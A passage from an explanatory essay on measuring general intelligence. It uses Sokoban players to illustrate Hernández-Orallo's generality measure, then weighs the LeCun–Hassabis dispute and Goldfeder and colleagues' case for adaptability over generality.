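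Hana and Ivo solve 30 levels each, so an ordinary score would not distinguish them. Hana can evidently handle almost any level up to a certain difficulty. Ivo solves some of the hardest levels but fails some of the easiest, perhaps because he knows tricks that work only on certain layouts. Jo is less capable than either of them but just as general as Hana. Ivo might also have failed the easy levels through carelessness. Hernández-Orallo's definition deals with this by counting a problem as solved only if the player would succeed in most attempts, for example 70%. A tester can find this out only by repeating the test.

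Unlike the g factor, the measure does not need a population, but it does need a scale of difficulty, which can reintroduce human bias. A level is hard for breadth-first search if it has many positions, whereas people may find it hard if the boxes get in each other's way. If the tester sorts levels by how many people fail them, a search program's successes will look scattered and the program will seem less general than it is. Sorting by the number of positions could make a person seem less general in the same way. Hernández-Orallo allows difficulty to be based on either other players' results or the resources that a solution requires, and the second option seems better for comparing different kinds of mind.

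The result also covers only the tasks in the table. A program that solves every Sokoban level up to some size and no larger ones would have perfect generality here, even though it could not play 2048. To measure general intelligence more broadly, a tester would have to put Sokoban, arithmetic and conversation on a single scale of difficulty, and researchers have not agreed on how to do that.

### Whether people are general

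If no mind can be good at everything, perhaps people do not have general intelligence either. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public argument about this in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they cannot remember and explore enough positions.

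Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat. But he argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and so, given enough time, memory and data, could in principle learn anything computable. He was also impressed that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

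LeCun and three colleagues developed his argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they say, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They consider Magnus Carlsen good at chess for a human being, but not objectively good.

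The two sides mean different things by "general". Hassabis means the ability to learn anything given unlimited resources. This definition is too easy to satisfy, since even blind search would solve any solvable Sokoban level with enough time and memory. A test could not use it to rank players, because it ignores how long they take.

Goldfeder and colleagues set the standard too high by counting all possible problems. Nearly all of those are like the shuffled boxes, with no pattern for anyone to find, and failing at them doesn't show that a mind is specialised. They also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none left for each task if it spread that energy over infinitely many. This assumes that every task needs its own share. A player who learns to think several moves ahead can use that skill in many games without spending energy on relearning it for each one.

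The chess example is stronger, because chess has short rules and plenty of structure, and people still play it far worse than an ordinary computer can. Human ability is therefore uneven even among orderly problems. But a player who loses to a specialist can still have general ability. Hernández-Orallo notes that people sometimes describe a general agent as "second-best" at everything. A person loses to a chess program at chess and to a bat at echolocation, but could beat the bat at chess and the chess program at nearly everything else.

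The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of remarkable things, and Hassabis accepts that brains have limits. Both positions are compatible with general intelligence as a capacity that helps with many kinds of unfamiliar problems, since such a capacity need not solve every problem or work equally well on all of them.

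Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of generality with adaptability, meaning how quickly a system learns new tasks that matter, including tasks that people cannot do. This avoids the argument about whether people are general, but somebody still has to decide which tasks matter. Few people would say Sokoban matters in itself, so by this standard a player's speed at learning it is worth measuring only if it helps predict how quickly the player will learn something more important.
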